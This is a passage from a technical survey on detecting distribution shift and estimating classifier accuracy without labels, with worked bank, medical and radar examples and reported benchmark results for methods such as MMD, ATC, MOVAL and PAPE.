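| Small rotation, movement and zoom | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Adversarial changes | 13% | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Images of class 0 removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
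| Only class 0 left, with image changes | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 10% detection rate for small noise amounts to three alarms in 30 runs, little more than a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. The 79% figure is an average over this particular set of shifts, so a monitor will do much worse where most shifts are subtle. Detection also depends on the share of images altered. With 100 new images, the test detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten.

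The row for removed images shows how such detection rates arise. Class 0 makes up about 10% of the images. Removing a tenth of those images lowers the class's share by 0.9 percentage points, removing half lowers it by 4.7, and removing all lowers it by 10. If the model recognizes class 0 confidently, the largest gap in the softmax output for that class is about the same size. With ten outputs, the test detects a gap only if it exceeds 7.7 points for 1,000 images or 2.4 points for 10,000. It should therefore detect only complete removal with 1,000 images, and half or complete removal with 10,000. That would be one third and two thirds of the runs, close to the reported 40% and 70%.

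### How dimension affects power

Sample size and dimension also limit every possible test. English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, give the smallest difference between two distributions that a test can reliably detect in the worst case. It shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s / (4s + d)),

where n is the sample size, d the number of dimensions and s the smoothness of the difference (roughly, how many derivatives it has). For s = 3, halving the detectable difference takes about 4.5 times as many samples in one dimension and about 13 times as many in ten. Reducing an image to a few numbers avoids much of this cost, but only if the change is visible in those numbers.

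Changes can be hard to detect even in low-dimensional data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, compared simulated particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson, using only four measurements per collision. Their test detected the difference 11% of the time with 1,000 collisions in each sample, 40% with 3,000 and 95% with 8,000.

### Later tests and a comparison from 2026

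Researchers have since improved kernel tests mainly by choosing better kernels. The kernel in *Failing Loudly* treats all differences between pixels alike. Liu and colleagues instead let a neural network learn which differences matter. For large samples, the power of a kernel test is approximately

Φ( √n × MMD²/s₁ − r/(√n × s₁) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, s₁ measures the sampling noise of MMD² when the distributions differ, and r is the alarm limit for n × MMD². The first term dominates as n grows, so they trained the network to maximize MMD²/s₁ on one half of the data and ran the permutation test on the other.

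They also showed that the domain classifier test is a kernel test, with an MMD equal to |accuracy − ½|. This helps explain its weakness, because a test that counts correct answers gives an image classified as new with 99% confidence the same weight as one at 51%. Comparing the classifier's average scores on old and new images recovers some of the information about confidence. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) offers another remedy, which detected blurred, swirled and noisy CIFAR-10 images more often than the plain classifier test, even with a poorly trained classifier.

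Two further tests combine many fixed kernels, so they need no training data. MMDAgg, as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes it, raises an alarm if any single kernel exceeds a specially adjusted limit. MMD-FUSE merges the results into one number, for which *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) gives the formula

FUSE = (1/λ) × ln( average over kernels of exp(λ × MMD²) ).

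A large λ brings this close to the largest MMD², and a small one brings it close to the average.

A common benchmark for these tests is CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 photographs that other researchers collected later to imitate the CIFAR-10 test set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, used it to compare eight tests, including two of their own. Their tests blend an old image x and a new image y as (1 − t)x + ty, and randomly swap the two weights. A neural network then predicts the difference y − x from the blend. If both images come from the same distribution, x and y are interchangeable, so the best prediction is zero. If the network's predictions point in the right direction on held-out pairs, the distributions differ.

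Each test had 2,021 images from either set. Those that need training used 1,000 for it and the other 1,021 for testing.

| Test | Detection rate on CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|
| Zero-flow, trained to predict the difference | 99.8% |
| Zero-flow, trained for power | 99.5% |
| MMD-FUSE | 94.0% |
| MMDAgg | 86.0% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 83.3% |
| Automated machine learning | 78.4% |
| Domain classifier, average score | 43.3% |
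| Domain classifier, accuracy | 40.1% |

False-alarm rates were all between 4.6% and 6.3%, so the differences in the table reflect differences in power. On a harder pair, ImageNet and its later replication ImageNetV2, with 2,000 images from each, the zero-flow test trained for power detected the shift 63.5% of the time. The learned kernel detected it 11.4% of the time and the domain classifiers 6.2%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

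The zero-flow tests perform best in these results, but the evidence comes from their inventors, who tuned them on additional validation data and left the learned kernel and the domain classifiers at their published settings. When Wang and colleagues compared 1,000 real CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 artificial ones from each of four generative models, the zero-flow test trained for power had the highest detection rates on three of the models, though these were only 32% to 40%. On the fourth, MMD-FUSE detected the difference 79% of the time, compared with 60% for the zero-flow test. The comparison doesn't include a test on softmax outputs, so it doesn't show whether the newer tests outperform the best one from 2018.

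### Detectable and harmful shifts

*Failing Loudly* shows that a test can correctly detect a shift that does not reduce a classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of a hundred objects, each seen from all sides. They trained a classifier on views from one half of the circle and ran it on views from the other half. The tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate on the new views as on the old ones. When the researchers shuffled the angles, the tests correctly detected no shift.

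The tests also indicated a shift between MNIST's official training and test images, which should come from the same distribution. The examples that the domain classifier labeled most confidently suggested that the difference was in the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training images and are more open and centered in the test images. A separate test on the sixes confirmed the difference, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni limit of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. The shift did not harm the model.

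Tests can also miss input changes that reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that existing models are substantially less accurate on CIFAR-10.1 than on the original test set, yet the domain classifiers detect the difference less than half the time. Adversarial changes make a model misclassify images while hardly altering the pixels. In Pullu and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels and on random projections detected none of these changes, and MMD detected 7%.

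*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) develops kernel tests for whether two data sets are close rather than identical, much as a bank can tolerate small changes in its score bands. But a classifier's error rates can still differ between two sets of images that are close, and tests for harmful shift try to control error rate.

Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest using a few labels. An expert labels the images that the domain classifier most confidently classifies as new, and the analyst checks how many of them the model gets right. In their experiments, this gave a good estimate of accuracy on the shifted data with one label per 100 to 1,000 images. However, the check deliberately uses the most unusual images. If only one image in ten has changed and the model gets half of those wrong, the check may show an error rate of 50% when the overall rate has risen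 by about five percentage points.

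## Estimating accuracy from confidence

A two-sample test can detect that a classifier's inputs have changed, but it doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy on the new inputs. The easiest way to estimate that accuracy is to average the confidence scores the classifier already produces on the unlabeled deployment data. If three predictions have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, this method, called average confidence, gives an estimated accuracy of 77%.

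### Why average confidence can equal accuracy

Let P(s) be the share of deployment inputs that the model classifies with confidence s. Then

average confidence = Σ P(s) × s,

accuracy = Σ P(s) × P(correct | s).

Calibration means that P(correct | s) = s, so the two sums are equal. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general form. It also shows that the variance of the estimate is at most 1/(4n) for n predictions, so the estimate approaches the model's true accuracy as n grows.

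The model has to be calibrated on the deployment data, not just on the reference data. The bank's model in the first section had confidences of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.98 for 5%, 20% and 75% of its reference predictions. If a new branch brings in harder applications and the shares become 10%, 40% and 50%, average confidence falls from 94% to 90%. The 90% estimate is correct if predictions at each confidence level are still right as often as before, which they were not in the recession example.

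Calibration also gives an interval. If the outcomes are independent, each prediction is like the toss of a biased coin whose chance of success is the confidence. The number of correct predictions then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which differs from the ordinary binomial in that every toss can have its own probability. For the three predictions above, the distribution is:

| Correct predictions | Calculation | Probability |
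|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 44.4% |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 43.2% |

A batch of 500 has too many combinations to list, but an algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform computes the exact distribution almost instantly. The variance of the number correct, Σ s(1 − s), gives a rough interval. For applications from the new branch's mix, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 87.5% to 92.5% with 500 applications and about 84% to 96% with 100.

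Kivimäki and colleagues checked these intervals on simulated predictions. They drew each outcome with a probability equal to its confidence, which guarantees calibration. In batches of 100 to 500, the 95% intervals contained the batch's true accuracy roughly 95% of the time. The bands then in use in NannyML, an open-source monitoring library from the company where two of the co-authors work, were much too wide. (NannyML's accuracy estimate itself is identical to average confidence.)

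The interval allows for chance but not for poor calibration. For the bank's 10,000 predictions in the recession, it runs from 93.6% to 94.4%, so even its lower end is 3 percentage points above the true accuracy of 90.6%. More unlabeled data would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

### Temperature scaling and difference of confidences

A neural network's average confidence is usually higher than its accuracy, even on reference data. Temperature scaling is a common correction. It divides the scores that go into the softmax by a number T, the temperature. For scores of 3, 1 and 0, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 84%. With T = 2, the scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probability drops to 63%. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same.

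*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) chooses the temperature T that makes average confidence equal to accuracy on the reference data. But the deployment data may need a different temperature, and finding it would require labels.

Difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the measured accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

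estimated accuracy = reference accuracy − (average confidence on reference data − average confidence on deployment data).

If the reference accuracy is 90% and average confidence falls from 95% to 91%, the estimate is 86%, whereas average confidence alone would give 91%. The estimate is exact if the model is overconfident by the same number of points on both data sets. If average confidence equals accuracy on the reference data, as it does after the temperature scaling just described, the two methods give the same estimate.

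The correction in difference of confidences helps whenever the gap between average confidence and accuracy has the same sign on the reference and deployment data, and is less than twice as large on the reference data as on the deployment data. For example, if a model is overconfident by five points on the reference data and four on the deployment data, average confidence is off by four points and difference of confidences by only one. Kivimäki and colleagues state that the correction helps only if overconfidence or underconfidence grows after the shift, which is too strict.

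### Average thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts the predictions with confidence above a single threshold instead of averaging their confidence. The analyst sets the threshold on the reference data. Here are ten reference cases and ten deployment cases, sorted by confidence.

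| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Prediction | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |
| Deployment confidence | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

1. Eight of the ten reference predictions are right, so the error rate is 20%.
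2. The analyst picks a threshold that leaves 20% of the reference cases, here two, below it. Any value between 0.66 and 0.74 will do, such as 0.70.
3. Four of the ten deployment cases fall below 0.70, so the estimated error rate is 40% and the estimated accuracy is 60%.

On the same numbers, average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 76% and difference of confidences gives 72%. The unlabeled data don't show which of the three estimates is closest to the true accuracy.

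In the table, the model got one of the two reference cases below the threshold right, and one of its two mistakes lies above the threshold at 0.86. These two cases cancel out, because ATC's estimate is exact whenever mistakes above the threshold are as frequent as correct predictions below it. The choice of threshold guarantees this balance on the reference data, and the method assumes that it also holds in deployment.

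ATC uses only the order of the cases, so overconfidence doesn't affect its estimate unless it changes that order. The analyst can also replace confidence with another score. Garg and colleagues tried negative entropy, Σ p × ln(p) over all the classes, which also takes into account the probabilities of the classes the model didn't predict. Predictions with probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence, but their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so the second counts as less certain. With only two classes, both scores put the cases in the same order, so the estimates agree.

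### When the threshold carries over

Garg and colleagues use a toy model to explain when the balance still holds after a shift. Each input has an informative feature and a spurious one. The informative feature is always positive for one class and negative for the other, and its size varies uniformly within a fixed range. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 and usually has the same sign as the informative one. In animal photographs, the informative feature might be the animal's shape and the spurious feature the background.

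For a numerical version, let the size of the informative feature range from 1 to 5, and let the classifier add the informative feature to three times the spurious one. It predicts the class from the sign of the total, and its confidence rises with the total's distance from zero. When the features agree, the total is at least 4 from zero and the prediction is always right. When they conflict, the result depends on the size of the informative feature:

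| Size of informative feature | Prediction | Distance from zero | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | wrong | 1 to 2 | no |
| 2 to 3 | wrong | 0 to 1 | yes |
| 3 to 4 | right | 0 to 1 | yes |
| 4 to 5 | right | 1 to 2 | no |

If the features conflict in 10% of the reference data, the model gets half of those inputs wrong and its error rate is 5%. ATC then sets the threshold at a distance of 1 from zero, which corresponds to a confidence of 73%, because exactly 5% of the inputs lie within that distance. If the features conflict in 40% of the deployment data, the error rate and the share of inputs below the threshold both rise to 20%. The estimate is exact for any share of conflicting inputs, because the error rate and the share below the threshold are both half of it.

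This balance no longer holds if the informative feature has a narrower range in deployment. If its size runs only from 1 to 3, the last two rows of the table no longer apply. The model then gets every conflicting input wrong, but only half of those inputs fall below the threshold. With 40% conflicting inputs, ATC still estimates an accuracy of 80%, while the true accuracy is 60%. The informative feature determines the class both before and after the change, so ATC can fail even under pure covariate shift.

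### The tests of 2022

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on images and text, using labels from the shifted data only to check the estimates. The next table gives the average estimation error in percentage points after temperature scaling, with negative entropy as ATC's score.

| Data and shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 0.80 |
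| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.89 | 6.07 | 2.85 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.59 |
| Living-17, same subpopulations | 10.46 | 10.14 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, unseen subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, same subpopulations | 16.14 | 15.58 | 10.26 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 18.26 |

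The natural ImageNet shifts come from differences in how people collected the images, as in ImageNetV2. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's classes into broader ones, so a model can learn a broad class from some of its members and be tested on others, such as different breeds of dog.

ATC has the smallest error in every row. It also beat estimators based on reweighting and on disagreement between models, which the next two sections cover. But an error of 18 points on unseen subpopulations is too large for most uses. For example, a bank that tolerates a two-point rise in the error rate would learn almost nothing from such an estimate.

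Temperature scaling made a large difference to average confidence, whose error on the natural ImageNet shifts was 18.13 points without it. Scaling mattered less for ATC and sometimes increased its error. On the artificially corrupted ImageNet images, it raised the error of ATC's entropy version from 2.61 to 4.89 points.

A regression can improve difference of confidences. The analyst alters labeled data in various ways, records how accuracy changes with average confidence, and fits a line. When Garg and colleagues fitted such a line on Living-17's original subpopulations and applied it to the unseen ones, the error fell from 24.41 to 13.26 points. ATC had an error of 10.22 points without any regression. The relation between confidence and accuracy differed substantially between the original and unseen subpopulations, so the line didn't fit the unseen ones well.

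### Smaller batches and tabular data

The 2022 tests used whole data sets, often with thousands of cases, but a monitor may have only a few hundred at a time. Kivimäki and colleagues therefore tested the three methods on batches of 500, using synthetic data with two features and two classes. They made some regions of the feature space easy to classify and others hard, then raised the share of hard cases from 20% to 60% without changing the probability of a label for a given input. They trained seven kinds of model and calibrated them with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to observed accuracy.

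With a straight boundary between the classes, the average estimation errors after calibration were 1.3 points for average confidence, 1.6 for difference of confidences and 4.9 for ATC. Sampling noise alone causes an error of about one point in batches of this size, so average confidence did nearly as well as possible. ATC did not meet Kivimäki and colleagues' minimal requirement that the estimation error be smaller than the actual change in accuracy. At the largest shift, logistic regression lost 3.0 points of accuracy, and ATC's estimate was off by 6.7.

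When a model is calibrated, ATC can give a worse estimate than average confidence does. Suppose 90% of predictions have a confidence of 0.94 and 10% have a confidence of 0.54. The error rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 46% = 10%, so ATC's threshold falls between the two groups. If the low-confidence share doubles to 20%, the error rate rises to 14%, but ATC's estimate rises to 20% because it counts every additional case below the threshold as a mistake, although 54% of them are right. Kivimäki and colleagues found the same tendency to underestimate accuracy in their simulations with perfectly calibrated confidences.

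Results with a circular boundary were much worse for two of the models. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, and its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%. It was well calibrated before the shift, but afterwards its average confidence differed from its accuracy by 26.8 points. Across all models and shifts, the correlation between calibration error and the estimation error of average confidence was at least 0.98. This estimate is therefore only as reliable as the model's calibration on the new data. These artificial tables favor average confidence because most of the models stayed nearly calibrated. The models in the image tests did not, which helps explain why the methods rank differently in the two studies.

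### Calibrating each class separately

A single temperature can make average confidence match overall accuracy and still be wrong for every class. Models trained mostly on one class tend to be overconfident when they predict it and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Consider a skin-lesion classifier with these reference results:

| Predicted class | Share of predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy |
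|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Malignant | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 88% | 88% |

At a specialist clinic, the classifier might label half of the lesions malignant. Average confidence would then be 72%, but accuracy would be 80% if each class's predictions were as reliable as before.

Li and colleagues address this problem with a tool called MOVAL. It sets a separate temperature for each predicted class, so that confidence matches accuracy within every class on the reference data. It can also set the correction in difference of confidences, or the threshold in ATC, separately for each class. It can combine several of these estimates by averaging their calibrated probabilities.

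The classification tests covered 197 shifts. Most were artificial corruptions of CIFAR images, with training sets in which the largest class had a hundred times as many images as the smallest. The others came from seven collections of skin-lesion images from institutions that had not supplied the training data. Separate calibration reduced the average error of every method:

| Method | One setting for all classes | One setting per class |
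|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.45 | 2.93 |

The combined estimate had an error of 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. This comparison and the table seem to use different averages, since plain ATC has an error of 4.38 points in the table. Li and colleagues chose different combinations for different tasks and measures, so someone with a new task also has to choose one and may not get the same benefit.

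Separate calibration also makes it possible to estimate measures other than accuracy. In image segmentation, where a model classifies every pixel, accuracy can be close to 100% even if the model misses a small lesion. The F1 score, which compares the marked region with the true one, is a better measure. Li and colleagues reduced the error in estimating F1 from 15.41 to 4.69 points on three-dimensional scans. For the classification tasks, the error fell from 21.25 to 13.95 points, which is still large.

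MOVAL relies on the relation between confidence and correctness within each predicted class staying the same on the new data. Li and colleagues designed it for changes of scanner, imaging protocol or hospital, and advise users to make sure that labeling practices and patient populations are similar. A changed mix of classes is less of a problem, but it still matters. When the test images came only from the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, calibrating each class separately still left an error of 21.7 points, down from 27.0. For severe shifts, Li and colleagues recommend labeling a small sample and recalibrating if necessary.

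### Overestimated radar detectors

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the error in average confidence to a mismatch between predicted and true class shares. The detectors in the paper classify radar echoes from the sea as targets, such as ships and buoys, or as clutter, the unwanted echoes from waves. Clutter changes with the weather, and a detector may remain confident in its predictions while missing most of the targets.

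In rough seas, a detector classifies 100 echoes, 50 of which come from targets. It labels 90 as clutter and 10 as targets, each with 98% confidence. The average confidence therefore implies an error rate of 2%. But because the detector labels only 10 echoes as targets, it misses at least 40 of the 50 targets, so the true error rate is at least 40%. The error rate is always at least as large as the difference between the predicted and true shares of any class.

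Zang and colleagues use this fact in a method they call probabilistic optimal transport. It assigns the detector's outputs to classes in the same shares as in the reference data, choosing the assignment with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for assigning an output to a class is one minus the probability the detector gave that class, at least in a two-class task. In the example, half of the outputs must go to "target". The 10 predicted targets go there with a penalty of 0.02 each, and 50 of the predicted clutter echoes stay in "clutter" with the same penalty. The other 40 must go to "target" with a penalty of 0.98 each. The average penalty, (60 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.98)/100 = 40.4%, is the estimated error rate.

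A second version counts the assignments whose cost exceeds a threshold set on reference data, as in ATC. This limits the effect of a few extreme costs.

The tests used 71 recordings of about a minute each, made in November 2022 by a radar on the Chinese coast at Yantai. Zang and colleagues trained a detector on each of eight recordings and tested it on the other 70. They grouped the tests by true error rate and gave every group equal weight, so that the many easy recordings wouldn't hide failures on the difficult ones. The errors are in percentage points.

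| Method | Target or clutter | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.17 | 38.28 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.45 | 35.11 |
| ATC, confidence score | 27.09 | 31.82 |
| Optimal transport | 3.76 | 9.51 |
| Optimal transport with threshold | 2.17 | 6.20 |

The improvement is large but depends on the true class shares staying roughly the same. If only 10 of the 100 echoes in the example come from targets, the detector could be right every time, but its outputs would be the same as before and optimal transport would still estimate an error rate of 40.4%. The share of echoes from targets may well change at sea when a convoy passes.

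Zang and colleagues prove that average confidence overestimates accuracy when the error rate it implies is smaller than the mismatch in class shares. Their proof doesn't cover other cases, and in some of them average confidence underestimates accuracy. For example, if a detector is always right but has only 60% confidence in each prediction, average confidence estimates its accuracy at 60% when it is actually 100%.

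### Learned evaluators

The methods above apply a fixed formula to the model's outputs. Another approach is to learn from many examples how accuracy changes when data shift. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network called MetaEvaluator to do this. MetaEvaluator estimates a model's accuracy on new data from inputs that include three measures of how far the model's internal representations of that data lie from those of its training data.

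The network learns from a set of reference models whose accuracy on many shifted data sets is known. Pham and colleagues generated about 2.5 million images and 3.4 million examples of a text task, translating questions into database queries. They then sampled 30,000 subsets of 10,000 examples each. The generated examples have labels, so the true accuracy of each reference model on each subset is easy to compute.

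MetaEvaluator also receives a context vector, a short list of numbers that represents the model under evaluation. For a new model, the analyst fits only this vector, using some of the labeled subsets. MetaEvaluator can then estimate the new model's accuracy on unlabeled data. The whole process takes one to two minutes per model, compared with about three hours for two earlier methods that require retraining.

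| Method | Database queries | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 15.86 | 16.55 |
| ATC | 17.72 | 17.49 |
| Average of the most similar labeled data sets | 9.74 | 9.74 |
| MetaEvaluator | 3.66 | 3.76 |

These are average estimation errors in percentage points for five unseen models in each task. The third row shows that looking up accuracy on similar data sets gives smaller errors than both confidence methods, and that the learned network reduces the remaining error by more than half. For five further language models, Pham and colleagues used only the text outputs and a separate network to represent them, and MetaEvaluator's error was 4.71 points.

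MetaEvaluator needs no labels for the data on which it estimates a model's accuracy, but it needs labeled data to adapt to each new model. It also assumes that shifts after deployment resemble those in its training examples, and that a similar distance from the training data implies a similar loss of accuracy. Pham and colleagues generated images with different lighting, materials, camera positions and backgrounds. A bank would have to generate labeled examples of changes in its applicants, and could do so only for changes it had thought of.

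## Reweighting old labels to estimate accuracy on tabular data

A bank's reference data contain labeled applicants of many kinds. If only the mix of applicants changes, the bank can estimate the model's new error rate from those old labels. The method, called importance weighting, gives more weight to the kinds of applicant that have become more common and less to those that have become rarer.

Let P_old(x) and P_new(x) be the shares of input x in the reference and deployment data. The error rate in deployment is

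Σ P_new(x) · P(wrong | x), summed over all inputs x.

Under covariate shift, the probability of each label for a given input stays the same, so P(wrong | x) does too. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_old(x) gives

deployment error = Σ P_old(x) · w(x) · P(wrong | x), with w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

The sum is now an average over the reference data, for which the bank has labels. With n reference cases, this average is the total weight of the cases the model got wrong, divided by n. The weight w(x) is called a density ratio.

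Suppose the model gets 5% of existing customers and 20% of newcomers wrong, and an advertising campaign raises the newcomers' share of applications from 10% to 40%.

| Group | Reference cases | Wrong | New share / old share | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 900 | 45 | 60% / 90% | 0.67 | 30 |
| Newcomers | 100 | 20 | 40% / 10% | 4 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 65 | | | 110 |

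The estimated error rate rises from 6.5% to 11%. This estimate is correct if the model's error rates are still 5% in one group and 20% in the other, which the bank can't verify from the applications alone.

### Weights from a classifier

The bank can find the weights by counting when there are only two groups. Counting fails with twenty attributes because most combinations of values occur once or never, but the bank can instead get the weights from a domain classifier.

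Let h(x) be the probability, according to this classifier, that a case x from the pooled data is new. If the pool contains n_old reference cases and n_new deployment cases, the odds h(x)/(1 − h(x)) are n_new · P_new(x) to n_old · P_old(x). The weight is therefore

w(x) = (n_old / n_new) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)).

For example, suppose the bank adds 500 new applications to its 1,000 reference cases, and 200 of the new applications come from newcomers. The pool then has 300 newcomers, 200 from the new applications and 100 from the reference cases. The odds that a newcomer in the pool is a new applicant are therefore 2, and the weight is (1,000/500) × 2 = 4, as before.

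A drift test only needs the classifier to guess right more often than chance, but weighting needs accurate probabilities. With samples of equal size, h = 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and h = 0.99 gives 99, so an error of one percentage point can double a weight.

### Missing counterparts and very large weights

Some new applicants may have no counterpart in the reference data. For them P_old(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined and the old labels can't be used to measure the model's accuracy. Suppose such applicants make up 20% of the new cases, and weighting gives an error rate of 6.5% for the other 80%. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 5.2% to 25.2%, depending on how many of the unfamiliar applicants the model gets wrong. This problem doesn't show up in the calculation, because the classifier still returns a finite weight for every reference case. The bank can look for such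 applicants by examining the applications to which the classifier assigns a probability near 1 of being new.

Even if every new applicant has a counterpart, a few old cases may carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, a formula from survey statistics, measures how much information this costs:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals the number of cases if all weights are equal. For the campaign, the 1,000 weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so n_eff is 500. If 990 cases instead had a weight of 0.5 and ten had a weight of 50.5, n_eff would be only 39, and a single mistake among those ten would raise the estimated error rate by five percentage points.

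The formula uses only the weights, so it can make the estimate look more precise than it is when the model often gets the heavily weighted cases wrong. In the campaign example, the standard error of the 11% estimate is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 500 ordinary cases.

An analyst can cap the weights to limit the influence of a few cases, but this biases the estimate towards the error rate on the old mix. Suppose the ten cases belong to a group with an error rate of 20%, and the other 990 to one with 5%. The true deployment error is 12.6%. With the weights capped at 5 and the weighted errors divided by the total weight, the estimate is 6.4%.

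### Combining weights with recalibration

Average confidence needs no weights, but it is wrong when a shift spoils the model's calibration. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use importance weights to restore the calibration. Their method for two-class models, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), has four steps:

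1. Train a domain classifier on the reference and deployment inputs, and compute a weight for each reference case.
2. Fit a curve from the model's scores to the true outcomes in the reference data, counting each case according to its weight.
3. Use the curve to convert the model's scores on the deployment data into recalibrated probabilities.
4. Estimate accuracy or another measure from these probabilities.

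Suppose the model gives 40 reference applicants a default probability of 30%. Six of the 30 existing customers in this group defaulted, as did six of the 10 newcomers. Twelve defaults out of 40 is 30%, so the score is calibrated. With the campaign's weights, the defaults count as 6 × 0.67 + 6 × 4 = 28 and the applicants as 30 × 0.67 + 10 × 4 = 60, so the recalibrated probability is 28/60, or 47%. If the model predicts that such an applicant will repay, the estimated chance that it is right falls from 70% to 53%. PAPE uses the new probabilities only for estimation, so the prediction doesn't change.

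The probabilities also give an expected confusion matrix, a table of how many predictions of each class are right and wrong. Here, a positive is a default.

| Default probability | Prediction | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | default | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| 0.7 | default | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| 0.4 | repay | | | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | repay | | | 0.2 | 0.8 |
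| 0.1 | repay | | | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected total | | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The expected accuracy is (1.6 + 2.3)/5 = 78%. The model should find 1.6 of 2.3 defaulters, a recall of 70%, and 1.6 of its two default predictions should be right, a precision of 80%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 1.6 / (2 × 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.7) = 74%. This F1 estimate is an approximation that improves with larger batches. Precision, recall and F1 are more informative than accuracy when one class is rare, as with small lesions in a scan.

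Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimating expected accuracy is at most the average calibration error that remains on the deployment data. This calibration error is zero under covariate shift if the weights and the fitted curve are exact. Estimating both accurately requires enough reference data, and the amount needed grows with the number of features. PAPE fails under concept shift and cannot recalibrate scores for applicants unlike any in the reference data.

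Białek and colleagues also show that without drift, PAPE's estimate varies no more than importance weighting's, because it averages probabilities instead of outcomes that are either right or wrong. Their comparison treats the recalibrated probabilities as exact, but a bank has to fit them to the weighted reference labels, so a few very large weights can distort PAPE's estimate too.

### Tests on census data

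Three of the paper's four authors work for NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software. The team tested PAPE on United States census data from 2015 to 2018, using five tasks, such as predicting a person's income bracket or employment, in each of the 50 states. For each task in each state, they trained five kinds of model on 2015 data and used 2016 data as the reference. They then estimated the models' performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After excluding small data sets and models that did worse than chance, they had 959 combinations of model and data set, with 36,557 batches.

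The next table gives the average estimation error in units of sampling noise. One unit is the standard deviation of the model's performance across random samples of 2,000 reference cases. For a model with 80% accuracy, that is about 0.9 percentage points. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
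| Reference performance, unchanged | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 2.10 | not run | not run |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated confidence, no weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

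Reverse testing trains a second model on the deployment inputs and the first model's predictions, then scores the second model on the reference labels. Confidence optimal transport is related to the method that did best on the radar echoes, but here it did worse than assuming that accuracy had not changed.

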